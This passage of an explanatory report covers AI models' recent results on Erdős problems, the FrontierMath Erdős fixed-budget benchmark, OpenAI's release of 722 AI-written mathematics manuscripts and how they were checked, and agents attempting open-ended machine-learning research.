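Most of the ingredients were already in the literature. Alon and colleagues trace the choice between factors and the sequence of number systems to earlier work, and name the growing number of coordinates as a novel part of the argument. Sawin explains why this step was hard to see. Taking more and more points from any one larger number system gives Erdős's old bound, and that calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing the number of coordinates, but considered it a daunting approach that often fails.

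The nine disagree about how much credit the model deserves. Arul Shankar thinks the proof shows that models can have original, ingenious ideas. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős problems, calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial extension of Erdős's grid and notes that it offers no powerful new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood believes a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample if it had spent similar effort looking for one. But most experts believed the conjecture, so nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

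Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the length of the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the grid to other number systems, and to let those systems grow while the primes stay small. He guesses that the full list is fairly short, though he would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. He also guesses that a famous proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz about a related problem would need a longer list. Picking one technique from 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so a proof that needed six such picks would need about 60 bits of hints. The more of these bits a model can supply for itself, the less its stored methods explain.

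Another system may have found much the same approach. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that many copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, working together without internet access, arrived at the central structure of the proof. The system's developers ran the test after OpenAI's announcement, when they already knew the conjecture was false, so this was an easier problem than the original.

### Results with a fixed budget

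Wood also objected that a single success doesn't show how often models claim proofs that turn out to be wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) addressed this in *FrontierMath Erdős* by choosing the problems in advance and reporting every failure. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open as of August 2026 and whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

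GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra brought its total to five in less systematic attempts with larger budgets. All the attempts cost more than 220,000 dollars. Astra tried 56 of the other 63 conjectures between two and five times each and solved none. The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and fail to translate it into Lean.

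One of the five concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different groups have the same sum. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best examples known before, the largest number was about 22 per cent of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be as small as one likes. The work cost 405 dollars, so it isn't one of the two results within budget.

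Astra also solved some problems more than once. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among its six solutions to one problem and three among its four solutions to another. A model that reproduced one stored proof would not vary like this. They warn, however, that a small, overlooked change to known methods may be enough to solve an open problem, and that experts need time to distinguish such a change from a new idea.

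Tsai (2026), in *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem*, quotes Gowers, who observed in August that the most notable results from language models had tended to be examples or counterexamples. At least one later result doesn't fit this pattern. Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, that every network with enough connections contains every branching tree of a certain size, and a single example can't prove a statement about every network.

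### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, most of them produced by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results that the company judged significant. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in computer science, and of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

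About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a mathematician still has to check that this statement matches the manuscript's claim and judge whether it matters. Before any model tried the problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom reviewed the statements that had no existing Lean version.

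The rest depend on ordinary checking, which has only begun. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one affected the other two, and revised 14 others. OpenAI says its own audit found the problem, while other reports credit outside experts. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal verification. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors that may be serious.

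Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell which kinds of problem the model fails to solve. Dividing 372 by 4,000 wouldn't give a success rate, because OpenAI chose what to publish and some groups contain only partial results.

### Research without a definite answer

A Lean proof either passes or fails, so a model can try many approaches and keep the one that works. Much research has no such check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

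Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and authors may judge their own questions by the answers they already have. Both models are older than Astra. Still, the agents completed the engineering and then failed, which suggests that carrying out a study and judging what makes it worthwhile are separate abilities, and that the mathematical results mainly test the first.

*FrontierMath Erdős* has the same limit, because Erdős and others supplied the questions. The model may have posed some of the questions in the October manuscripts itself. Several mathematicians suggested this to Scientific American, because certain questions were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked about this.
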